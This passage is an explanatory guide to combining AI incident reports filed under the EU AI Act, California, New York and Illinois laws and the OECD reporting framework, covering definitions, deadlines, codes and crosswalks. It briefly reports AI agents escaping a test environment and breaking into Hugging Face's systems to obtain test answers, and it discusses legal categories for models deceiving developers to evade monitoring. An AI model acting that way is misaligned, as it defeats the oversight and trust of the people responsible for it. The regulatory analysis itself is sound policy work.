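# Common codes and crosswalks for combining AI incident reports filed under different laws

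## Why incident reports from different laws cannot simply be added together

An AI incident report is a written account of an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it, usually submitted by the company that built or operates the system. Several governments now require these reports. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to notify authorities of "serious incidents". California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to notify state officials of "critical safety incidents". Each law creates a reporting regime, consisting of a duty to report, a form, deadlines and an authority that receives the reports. The three states share a definition of the events that companies must report, but the EU's definition is different, and its form and deadlines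 also differ from California's.

An authority that collects incident reports under one law has good reason to want those filed under others. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) presents California's SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later decisions, because AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in the wrong policy, while waiting may leave society exposed. But the duty to report covers only grave events, which should be rare in any one place, and three or four reports are too few to tell a recurring failure from a fluke. Many governments have no reports at all. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that ten of the twenty have no reporting duty of their own, including France and Germany, whose duties come directly from EU law.

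Pooling can also add detail to events an authority already knows about. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite research on collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports in the federal database and added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from other sources. Knowledge of an AI failure may be similarly spread among a developer, its customers and the people harmed.

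In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) urged countries to align their reporting before setting up schemes, because aligning it later would be costly and inefficient. The EU and the American states have since introduced separate requirements. Anyone who wants a joint count now has to take reports that companies wrote for different purposes and recode them into shared categories.

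### Two authorities with three reports each

Suppose that two authorities, North and South, each announce that they received three "serious" AI reports last year. A newspaper adds the figures and prints that there were six serious AI incidents. The reports (all invented) are these:

| North's three reports | South's three reports |
|---|---|
| A dosing assistant recommended ten times the right dose, and the patient spent a week in hospital | A dosing assistant recommended ten times the right dose, and a nurse noticed in time |
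| A warehouse robot broke a worker's arm | The same broken arm: the robot's maker has its headquarters in South and had to report there as well |
| An AI controller shut down a water plant for two days | An AI agent entered a power company's control network, and staff removed it before it changed anything |

Both laws cover injuries and the loss of essential services. In North, an incident is "serious" only if one of these has happened, while South also includes incidents in which one plausibly could have happened. The newspaper therefore counted the broken arm twice in its total of six and mixed two narrow escapes with three cases of actual harm.

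An *event* is what happened in the world, and a *report* is one document about it, so the broken arm is one event with two reports. Events are not always this easy to count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsettled whether repeats of one failure make one incident or many, and how to count harm that a single model spreads over many people or deployments. If the two dosing assistants run on the same faulty model, an authority could defend counting their failures as one incident or as several, so it needs a rule before it starts to count. The EU's rules for computer failures in the financial sector already provide for grouping related incidents that share a root cause (*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, 2026).

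A *field* is one question on a report form, such as the date or the type of harm. A *code list* is the fixed set of answers allowed in a field. In North's severity field, for example, the choices might be "serious" and "not serious". Where a field has no code list, reporters answer in their own words, and this *verbatim text* should stay in the file unchanged even if someone adds codes later. A *taxonomy* is a code list whose categories are ordered, usually from broad to narrow, such as physical harm, then injury, then fracture.

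One event can take several codes at once because it has several independent aspects, or *facets*. The broken arm has a harm (a fracture), a cause (perhaps a faulty sensor) and a system (a warehouse robot). Sidhu and colleagues find that existing AI taxonomies differ mainly in whether they sort incidents by cause or by harm. A database can use both kinds together. But to move between two lists of harms, an analyst needs a *crosswalk*, a table that shows which code in one scheme corresponds to which code in the other, and how closely. Analysts usually use crosswalks to recode reports from every regime into a *common record*, a shared set of fields.

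### Harm that happened and harm that could have

The difference between North and South also runs through the real definitions. The OECD offers the most widely shared pair, the product of what the OECD's *Name it to tame it* describes as more than 18 months of deliberation among experts and policymakers. As Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set it out, an **AI incident** is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four kinds of harm:

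- injury to people or damage to their health, mental health included;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- damage to property, to communities or to the environment.

An **AI hazard** is an event or circumstance of the same sort that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. The OECD definitions therefore class a near miss, such as the dose the nurse caught, as a hazard rather than an incident.

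These definitions deliberately leave room for interpretation. Perset and Aranda add a category of "serious" AI incident but let each jurisdiction decide what is serious. The boundaries between the four kinds of harm can also vary by country. Damage to an election belongs under critical infrastructure in countries that class elections that way, but may belong under harm to communities elsewhere. Two careful officials could therefore both follow the OECD text and file the same event under different categories.

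The EU's "serious incident" also requires that harm has actually occurred. The independent public databases of AI incidents are broader. Sidhu and colleagues quote the AI Incident Database as accepting an alleged "harm or near harm event", while the AIAAIC Repository includes events that could cause harm. The three American state laws require actual harm for some incidents but not for others. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, count four categories of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm; the fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer.

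The problem is worse when frameworks use the same word for different things. Wei and Heim describe four stages. A *hazard* is a flaw in the system, a *situation* arises when that flaw meets the outside world, a *near miss* is an event that could have done harm but did not, and a *harm event* is one that did. They use "incident" for both near misses and harm events, while the OECD's "incident" requires actual harm, so an analyst who matched the two terms would count every near miss as harm. Their "near miss" belongs under the OECD's "hazard", and their "hazard" only partly matches the OECD's.

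A rule that covers only actual harm keeps the number of reports down and gives companies a somewhat firmer test. A rule that includes near misses brings in warnings before anyone is hurt, which is why international aviation rules require near misses to be investigated, without assigning blame. Reports filed under both kinds of rule can be combined without settling which is better, as long as the common record has one field for whether harm occurred and another for how bad it was or would have been.

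### A common form, a common code and a common threshold

People who call for "harmonised" incident reporting may want any of three things. With a common *form*, every reporter answers the same questions. With a common *code*, every reporter or analyst picks from the same answers, with the same meanings. With a common *threshold*, the same events trigger a report everywhere. A crosswalk helps more with some of these than with others.

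Crosswalks work best for codes. North's "serious" always corresponds to actual harm, so one line in the table is enough to convert it. South's "serious" can correspond to either actual harm or a near miss, so a coder has to read the verbatim text, find that the nurse noticed in time, and choose "near miss". If South had passed on its codes without the descriptions, the coder would have to enter "harm not known". The crosswalk therefore works well, but it depends on the reporter's own words having survived. Much similar work remains outside the law too. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) finds that public AI incident databases are hard to merge because they lack a standard schema, and contrasts this with cybersecurity, which has long had standard identifiers for software vulnerabilities.

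Differences between reporting forms are harder to reconcile, because an analyst cannot recode information that nobody reported. Sidhu and colleagues compared the European Commission's report template with the OECD's proposed framework. The Commission's template has separate fields for when an incident started, ended and was detected, while the OECD framework has one field, for the first known occurrence. An analyst can map the Commission's start date to that field with little loss, but cannot recover a detection date from an OECD-style report. The Commission's template also concentrates on users when recording who was affected, while the OECD framework has a list that includes children, workers and businesses. The state laws yield even less information, little more than a date and a brief summary in Arnold and Llerena's reading.

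The written description sometimes fills these gaps, for example by mentioning that the injured user was a child. When it does not, the field must read "not asked", which is different from "no children affected". The two are easy to confuse in a spreadsheet, where both tend to end up as an empty cell. Perset and colleagues favour yes-or-no questions and predefined choices for much of their framework because these make answers easier to compare. They also intend the framework to complement national requirements, not replace them, so forms will still differ even among countries that adopt it.

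A crosswalk cannot correct for differences in the laws' reporting thresholds, because if a law did not require anyone to report an event, there may be no report to recode.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on its models had escaped from a closed test environment during an internal evaluation. The agents had then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena thought it doubtful that the state laws required a report. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. Yet Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the same event was reportable in the EU. On these readings, one of the year's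 best-known AI incidents would be counted in the EU but not in California, and a reader who compared the two totals would learn more about the laws than about the safety of the systems.

Even within one regime, the reports filed may not match the events that the law covers. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reported that the EU's AI Office knew of another OpenAI incident, involving RubyGems, but had received no formal report. The article adds that the law is not entirely clear on how serious an event must be. Companies may also report more than the law requires. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a post on a training company's website, describes a filing that the EU's AI Act perhaps did not require. The number of reports can therefore depend on how cautious companies are, even when the events are the same.

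An analyst can limit the distortion by comparing only events that every law in the comparison would have covered, which is safe but may leave very few. Recording the *legal trigger*, the clause that made each event reportable, also helps later users see which kinds of event each law does not cover. Press reports and voluntary disclosures can reveal some of the missing events. For example, the public knows about the Hugging Face break-in from the two companies and from outside investigators. These sources belong in a separate column because they depend on publicity rather than a legal duty to report.

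For North and South, the corrected count looks like this:

| | North | South | Distinct events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Near miss | no duty to report | 2 | at least 2 |

The entries in the top row can now be compared. Further work on the codes will not make the bottom row comparable, because North may have had no near misses last year or two hundred.

### The order of the work

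To combine reports, an analyst first reads each one beside the law that produced it, to see what every form contains and what triggered the report. The analyst then chooses a common record, for which the OECD's 29 criteria are the obvious starting point, and a code list for each field that needs one. The next step is to build a crosswalk from each regime's codes to the shared ones. A coder then uses it to recode the reports, keeping the verbatim text and the legal trigger alongside the new codes. A second coder recodes the same reports without seeing the first coder's choices, and the two compare results and go back to the original wording where they disagree. Laws, forms and AI systems will keep changing, so someone also has to be responsible for the code lists, date each version, and revise the crosswalk when a regime changes its form.

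## What the EU, California and New York require developers to report

Before recoding an incident report, an analyst needs to know six things about the law behind it: who has to report, which events trigger a report, when the reporting period starts, how long it lasts, what the report must contain and who receives it. The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties, so the analyst has to answer these questions for each. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and Article 55(1)(c) covers the largest general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and AI agents. Both articles use the term "serious incident", but the duties differ on almost everything else. California, New York and Illinois have one duty each.

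### High-risk systems in the EU: Article 73

The AI Act treats a system as *high-risk* if it serves a sensitive purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit or law enforcement. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU product-safety laws in Annex I, which cover products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The duty to report falls on the *provider*, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, mainly has to alert the provider and the authorities.

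Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- (a) someone dies or suffers serious damage to their health;
- (b) critical infrastructure is disrupted in a way that is both serious and irreversible;
- (c) someone breaches EU rules that exist to protect fundamental rights;
- (d) property or the environment suffers serious harm.

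This is close to the OECD's definition of a *serious* AI incident, though the OECD also counts serious harm to communities and does not limit rights violations to those under EU law. The letters (a) to (d) make good codes for the legal trigger because deadlines and exemptions depend on them.

The Act does not explain how bad "serious" is. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, released in September 2025, proposes a reading for each outcome:

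| Outcome | What the draft guidance would count |
|---|---|
| Harm to health | A stay in hospital or a longer one, temporary or permanent impairment of the body, a life-threatening illness, a psychological illness that disrupts daily life |
| Disruption of infrastructure | Damage that requires physical rebuilding, records that no one can restore, a substation that would take years to replace |
| Breach of fundamental rights | Only breaches that interfere significantly, and on a large scale, with rights in the EU Charter |
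| Harm to property | Damage that stops the property from serving its purpose and exceeds 5% of the purchase price |
| Harm to the environment | Contamination or disruption of ecosystems, judged by extent, duration and reversibility |

The draft is not quite consistent on rights. It requires interference with rights to be large-scale, but its examples of indirect harm include one person who is refused a loan after a credit-scoring system wrongly flags them as unreliable. Two providers could reach opposite decisions about whether to report such a case.

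The Commission treats a malfunction as the cause of harm if the harm would not otherwise have occurred in the form it did. Other people's decisions can be part of the causal chain, as when a system misreads a scan and a physician relies on the result. But the Commission would exclude harm that comes from users' own unexpected errors, so EU files will contain few cases of pure user error, however common these are in practice.

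The deadlines are in the Act itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a consolidated text that includes the 2026 amendments, a provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest permissible date depends on the outcome:

- 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 10 days for a death;
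- 15 days for anything else.

The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", roughly an unlawful act that harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in several member states. Under the draft guidance, the act must also be a serious incident, which excludes harm that is only likely.

All of these periods run from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. A provider can submit an incomplete report and complete it later. If nobody knows after two days whether a disruption is irreversible, the Commission would still have the provider file an initial report. Some of these early reports will turn out not to concern serious incidents. A shared database therefore needs a status such as "later found not to qualify", so an analyst can exclude the event from a count without deleting the report.

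Reports normally go to the *market surveillance authority*, the national regulator that checks products on sale, in each member state where the incident occurred. An incident in three countries can thus produce three reports, and the Commission could receive all three because each national authority must notify it. The draft guidance expects deployers to inform the provider and the authorities within 24 hours, and to take over the provider's duties if the provider does not answer within another 24. The authorities may therefore receive two accounts of one event, one from the company that built the system and one from the organisation using it.

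If the provider does not know where an incident happened, the draft substitutes the deployer's place of business, so an analyst who maps incidents by country could be showing where deployers are based rather than where the incidents happened.

The Commission released a report template with the draft guidance and took comments on both until 7 November 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The Act had set August 2025 as the deadline for the guidance. It is still a draft, according to a page from Latvia's central bank that takes account of the July 2026 amendments (Latvijas Banka, *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*). Parts of the text have bracketed dots where an example or a criterion should be. Anyone who codes seriousness by these thresholds should record which version they used,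 because the final guidance may change the thresholds.

### Incidents that other EU laws take over

Article 73 requires far fewer reports than the definition of a serious incident suggests. If the AI system is a medical device or part of one, the provider reports only outcome (c), breaches of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to providers of Annex III systems who already have an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law. The draft guidance applies it to AI that helps run water, gas, heating, electricity, road traffic or digital infrastructure, where two EU directives on cybersecurity and essential services already require reports. It also applies it to credit-scoring and insurance systems whose provider is a financial firm with its own duty to report computer failures.

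Article 73 no longer covers machinery either. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the EU's machinery law to a part of Annex I to which Article 73 does not apply. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery law, including one on incident reports, to apply by 2 August 2028. The draft guidance predates this change and still gives machinery as an example of a covered product.

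The three invented cases from North in the previous section show how much this removes. A dosing assistant is probably a medical device, a warehouse robot is machinery, and a water plant is critical infrastructure. All three cases involved actual harm, and two people were badly hurt, yet probably none would produce an Article 73 report. (The water plant would fail on a second ground, since a two-day shutdown is reversible.)

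An Article 73 total therefore covers only some of the serious AI incidents in the EU. For a fuller count, an analyst would also need files from the regulators of medical devices, machinery, networks and finance. Their forms may have no field for whether AI was involved, so the analyst might have to search the descriptions.

### When Article 73 starts to apply

The Digital Omnibus also postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, but published accounts differ on whether incident reporting is among them. Latvijas Banka says the reporting duty starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The *Article 73* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu, a widely used guide to the Act, gives 2 August 2026. Law firms' summaries do not settle the question. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) refers to obligations for high-risk systems in general, and Cuatrecasas'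 *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes a delay to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III.

Cuatrecasas reads the wording correctly. The amended Article 113 postpones only those three sections, and Article 73 is elsewhere, in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.

In practice, Article 73 has nothing to apply to yet, because it binds providers of high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk, Article 6 in Section 1 of Chapter III, takes effect on the two later dates. The amended Article 111(2) supports this reading, because it exempts high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III takes effect unless their design later changes significantly. The Latvian dates are therefore the ones to plan around. A provider could still report earlier out of caution, and an analyst should label such a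 report as voluntary.

The exemption for older systems will also affect the figures for years. It covers new units of an existing type and model if the design stays the same. The provider of a hiring system that goes on sale in 2026 and never changes significantly may never have to file an Article 73 report, even if the system harms applicants. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. As companies replace older products, the duty will cover more systems, so the number of reports could rise even if AI systems were becoming safer.

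### General-purpose models in the EU: Article 55(1)(c)

Since 2 August 2025, the Act has required providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents, and to report relevant information and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Reports go to the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

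The Act gives no number of days and no list of contents for these reports. Both come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign as a way of showing that they comply. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the Code's deadlines:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
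- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model);
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

The company then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A company that has not signed the Code only has to report "without undue delay". Recording whether the reporter was a signatory is useful because a report that would be late for a signatory may be on time for a company that has not signed.

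The Code's reporting deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved, which can be long after the harm. If a patient dies in March and the developer learns only in May that its model contributed, a report in May can still be on time. The gap between the event and the report then includes the time before the developer knew, so an analyst should not treat it as evidence of slow reporting.

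The five-day category has no counterpart in the four outcomes of Article 3(49). The European Commission explains in its draft guidance that this definition concerns AI systems, and that the Code and separate guidelines adapt the term to models. A "serious incident" in a report about a model can therefore be a security breach in which nobody was hurt, while an Article 73 report requires one of the four outcomes. A crosswalk with a single entry for "EU serious incident" would mix the two. Herbosch notes that OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face to the AI Office.

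Reports about models should also be the most informative of any regime's. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the required details:

- the timeline of the incident;
- the harm and the people affected;
- the chain of events and the model's part in it;
- the corrective actions;
- an analysis of the root cause.

The Commission has published a template with fields for this information. It appeared on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, and is separate from the draft template for high-risk systems.

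Signatories must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and public incident databases, and give users and other companies a way to report problems. This should bring in cases that developers would otherwise miss. An official report and a public database entry may therefore both come from the same newspaper article, in which case neither confirms the other.

The Commission has already had to seek information beyond the reports. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays an account that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety and security practices. Anyone counting incidents would want the reports themselves to include the first two answers.

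### Which reports go to the AI Office

Until the Digital Omnibus, reports about models went to the AI Office and reports about high-risk systems went to national authorities. The amended Article 75 now sends some of the second kind to the AI Office too. They concern two groups of high-risk systems:

- systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model, or by another company in the same group;
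- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that are one themselves.

The first group has exceptions. National authorities keep systems in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide. (Cuatrecasas describes one of these exceptions as biometric systems, but the point of Annex III that it cites, point 2, is the one on critical infrastructure.)

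Which authority receives an incident report can therefore depend on who built the system. A model developer that sells a hiring tool running on its own model reports a serious incident to the AI Office. An unrelated start-up that sells an almost identical tool on the same model reports to the national authority where the incident occurred. If both tools failed in the same way for the same reason, neither authority would see the pattern from its own files alone.

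The AI Office must pass the information on to one national market surveillance authority, in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a company with its representative in Ireland sells a tool that discriminates against applicants in Spain, only the Irish authority receives the information automatically. For these systems, an analyst who wants to sort incidents by place of harm has to start from the AI Office's files.

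### California: four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It binds *frontier developers*, companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's figure, so some models fall under the EU duty and not the Californian one. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
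2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The second and fourth depend on the law's definition of *catastrophic risk*, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human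 oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

These thresholds are far above the EU's. In the EU, a single death is enough. Under the Commission's draft, damage to a €20,000 machine could also count as serious once it passed €1,000, if the machine no longer worked. In California, property damage alone has to exceed $1 billion. If a model helped a poisoner kill ten people, the incident would probably fall outside all four categories, because ten is fewer than 50 and the developer never lost control of the model.

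A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency. The most urgent disclosures may therefore go first to agencies other than Cal OES.

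The law requires Cal OES's reporting mechanism to cover only four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement of what happened;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model, meaning use inside the developer's own company.

The second item is useful for recoding the reports, since it should identify the legal trigger directly. The fourth separates failures inside a laboratory from failures among the public. But developers are not required to report the cause, the victims, the type of harm or their response, so a coder can record these only if the short statement mentions them. California lets developers amend a report when they learn more but, unlike the EU, does not require a final report, so many Californian records may never include a cause.

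The reporting portal also receives material that does not belong in a count of developers' incident reports. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, members of the public as well as developers can submit incidents in confidence. Large developers also use the portal to submit summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of frontier models. These are assessments of what might happen, so counting each one as an incident would add four a year for every large developer, even if nothing had gone wrong.

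### New York and Illinois

Much of the 2025 commentary on New York's RAISE Act describes an early version that never took effect. The legislature passed that version in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing on changes with legislators. The final text followed in March 2026 and applies from 1 January 2027.

The first version defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Commentary that mentions "100 deaths" refers to this version. The final text instead adopts California's definitions, which use a threshold of more than 50 people.

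The final law covers fewer near misses than the June 2025 version, despite its lower number. The June version covered "safety incidents", which included the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of technical controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. These were reportable even if no one was hurt, provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Under the final text, a theft of weights is reportable only if death or injury results. A crosswalk based on the older commentary would contain several New York categories that no report will use.

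New York's final law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, a shorter deadline than California's. The governor's office described the 72 hours as starting when the developer determines that an incident occurred. Reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, whereas the first version of the law would have sent them to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Reports again need to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a plain statement of what happened.

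Illinois's SB 315 defines a critical safety incident the same way as the California and New York laws, so one set of trigger codes can serve all three states. Each report still needs a code for the state that received it. A company that operates nationwide may have to report one event to all three states, and because they share a definition, those reports are easy to mistake for three separate events.

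### The rules side by side

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider, sometimes the deployer | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Frontier developer; the public may report too | Frontier developer |
| Trigger | Four serious outcomes, with exemptions for several sectors | Similar outcomes, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds of critical safety incident | As in California |
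| Clock starts | Provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident | Provider learns that its model was involved | Developer discovers the incident | Developer determines that an incident occurred |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Contents | Draft template | Timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, model's role, response, root cause | Date, reasons, short statement, internal use or not | Date, reasons, short statement |
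| Recipient | National market surveillance authority or AI Office | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Cal OES; urgent cases to another suitable authority | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Applies from | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The different deadlines affect what the reports can contain. Suppose that in March 2027 an AI agent escapes its operator's control inside a European hospital's network and a patient dies. The developer, which has signed the EU's Code, learns of the death and its model's role on 5 March. It must report to New York by 8 March, to the AI Office by 15 March and to California by 20 March. If the agent is still active and other patients are in danger, California's 24-hour rule requires one disclosure by 6 March.

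The developer may not know on 8 March how the agent escaped but may have a good explanation by 20 March. A coder could then correctly enter "cause unknown" for the New York report and "faulty access controls" for the California report. An analyst who did not know the dates might think the reports conflict or describe two separate events. The common record therefore needs separate fields for the date of the event, the date the developer became aware of it and the date of the report. It also needs a field for whether the report is initial, interim or final.

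### Events that only one regime captures

Some events are reportable under one set of rules but not under the others. The cases below are invented, and the answers assume that all of the rules are in force.

| Event | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small firm's hiring system rejects thousands of applicants because of their ethnicity | Yes | No, unless a model with systemic risk contributed | No |
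| Thieves copy a frontier model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes, within 5 days | No |
| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a greater catastrophic risk, and nobody is hurt | No | Probably not | Yes |
| A patient dies after following a general chatbot's advice about drugs | Probably not | Yes, if the model contributed | No, unless a loss of control caused the death |

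Discrimination is the clearest gap in what the American state laws require developers to report. It does not count as an injury or a catastrophic risk under those laws, no matter how many people it affects. A joint table should therefore list discrimination in California as "not reportable" rather than as zero.

The California and New York laws treat deception by a model as an incident in its own right because it may warn of something worse. The EU's rules for models would normally cover deception only once it led to one of the listed harms or to a security breach, such as the model copying its own weights to an outside computer. State reports may therefore be the only official record of models that deceive their developers without causing damage.

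Only a few extreme events are reportable under every regime. A clear example would be an AI agent that escapes control and kills someone, if the agent runs on a frontier model and is also a high-risk system outside the exempt sectors. A comparison limited to such events would probably have no cases in most years.

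## The OECD common reporting framework as the shared record

The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework provides a record that does not depend on any one law's definitions. It has 29 fields, which the OECD calls *criteria*, and many of them have a code list. Perset and colleagues designed it mainly as a data format, so an authority can use the fields with its existing form or website.

### How the OECD chose the criteria

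The OECD team started from four existing schemes:

- the OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems (2022), with 37 criteria for describing a system to policymakers;
- the AI Incident Database, whose two taxonomies have 70 and 18 criteria;
- the OECD's Global Portal on Product Recalls, which has 16 criteria and carries recall notices from 47 jurisdictions;
- the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), a public database of AI incidents in the news, with 27 criteria.

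The team drew 88 candidate criteria from the four schemes and grouped them into eight dimensions. It kept ten *recurrent* criteria, such as the country and the people affected, because each appears in at least three of the schemes. It then added 19 *complementary* criteria to cover what those ten leave out, such as who submitted the report and how large the harm was.

Appearing in three schemes is a weaker test because the schemes are not independent. The OECD modelled AIM's search filters on its own classification framework, so a criterion found in one was likely to be in the other. None of the four schemes collected reports that developers had filed under an AI law, which may be why the common reporting framework has no field for the legal trigger or for the day the company learned of the incident.

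The table shows how many candidates survived in each dimension. Mandatory criteria are in bold.

| Dimension | Candidates | Kept | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 | **1 title**; **2 description**; **3 how the AI system relates to the incident**; **4 submitter**; 5 date of first known occurrence; 6 country; **7 supporting material**; 8 name and version of the system; 9 organisation that developed or deployed it |
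| Harm details | 17 | 4 | **10 severity**; **11 harm type**; 12 amount of harm; 13 unintended or wrongful use |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | 14 affected stakeholders; 15 adverse impact on human rights; 16 OECD AI Principles concerned |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 | 17 industry; 18 business function; 19 critical infrastructure; 20 breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | 21 link to the training data |
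| AI model | 15 | 3 | 22 link to the model; 23 usage rights; 24 interaction of several AI systems |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 | 25 task; 26 maximum autonomy |
| Other information | 6 | 3 | 27 action taken; 28 steps to reproduce the incident; 29 anything else |

The team made its deepest cuts to the technical dimensions, keeping only four of the 25 candidates on data and models, one of which is about the licence. An analyst will usually learn more from a record in this format about the harm and its setting than about what went wrong inside the model.

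The metadata include the submitter's relation to the incident, so an analyst can tell a developer's account from that of a user or an injured person. Under harm details, the amount of harm can be a sum of money or a number of deaths, injuries or people affected. The people and planet dimension has separate lists of stakeholders and principles, such as fairness and safety.

The framework codes industries with the International Standard Industrial Classification, which statistical offices already use. The framework's list of critical infrastructure puts electoral systems under government operations. Coders can use this list as a default for what counts as critical infrastructure, which the OECD's definitions leave each country to decide.

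The OECD's criteria on training data, the model and interacting systems are checkboxes with room for a short explanation, and system names are free text. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's template instead identifies a product by its EU database number, serial or batch number, and software version. Those details are better for telling whether two reports concern the same product, while the OECD's criteria describe more fully how people were using it.

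### The answers for severity, harm, cause and autonomy

The *severity* list has five codes: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. Only the last three mean that harm occurred, so an analyst can tell from the code whether anyone or anything was harmed. The meaning of "serious" still varies by country.

The framework lets reporters select more than one severity. An event that injured one person and endangered a hundred could be coded as both an "incident" and a "serious hazard". A joint count needs a rule for such cases, for example giving precedence to any code for actual harm.

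The *harm type* list has seven codes:

- physical;
- psychological;
- reputational;
- economic or property;
- environmental;
- public interest or critical infrastructure;
- human or fundamental rights.

Most of these subdivide the four kinds of harm in the OECD's definition of an AI incident, although "reputational" has no obvious counterpart there. Harm type is mandatory even for hazards, and the list has no code for "none". A coder recording the dosing error that a nurse caught in time would presumably enter "physical" for the injury the patient escaped. Anyone who then searched for physical harm without checking severity would count that patient as injured.

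For *how the AI system relates to the incident*, there are six codes. Reporters can choose several and explain each in their own words.

| Code | Meaning | The OECD's example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | A malfunction or wrong output was the main reason | A self-driving car misreads road signals and crashes |
| Contributing factor | The system played a secondary part | A traffic system adds to congestion during an emergency |
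| Failure to act | The system missed something it should have handled | A fraud detector does not flag suspicious transactions |
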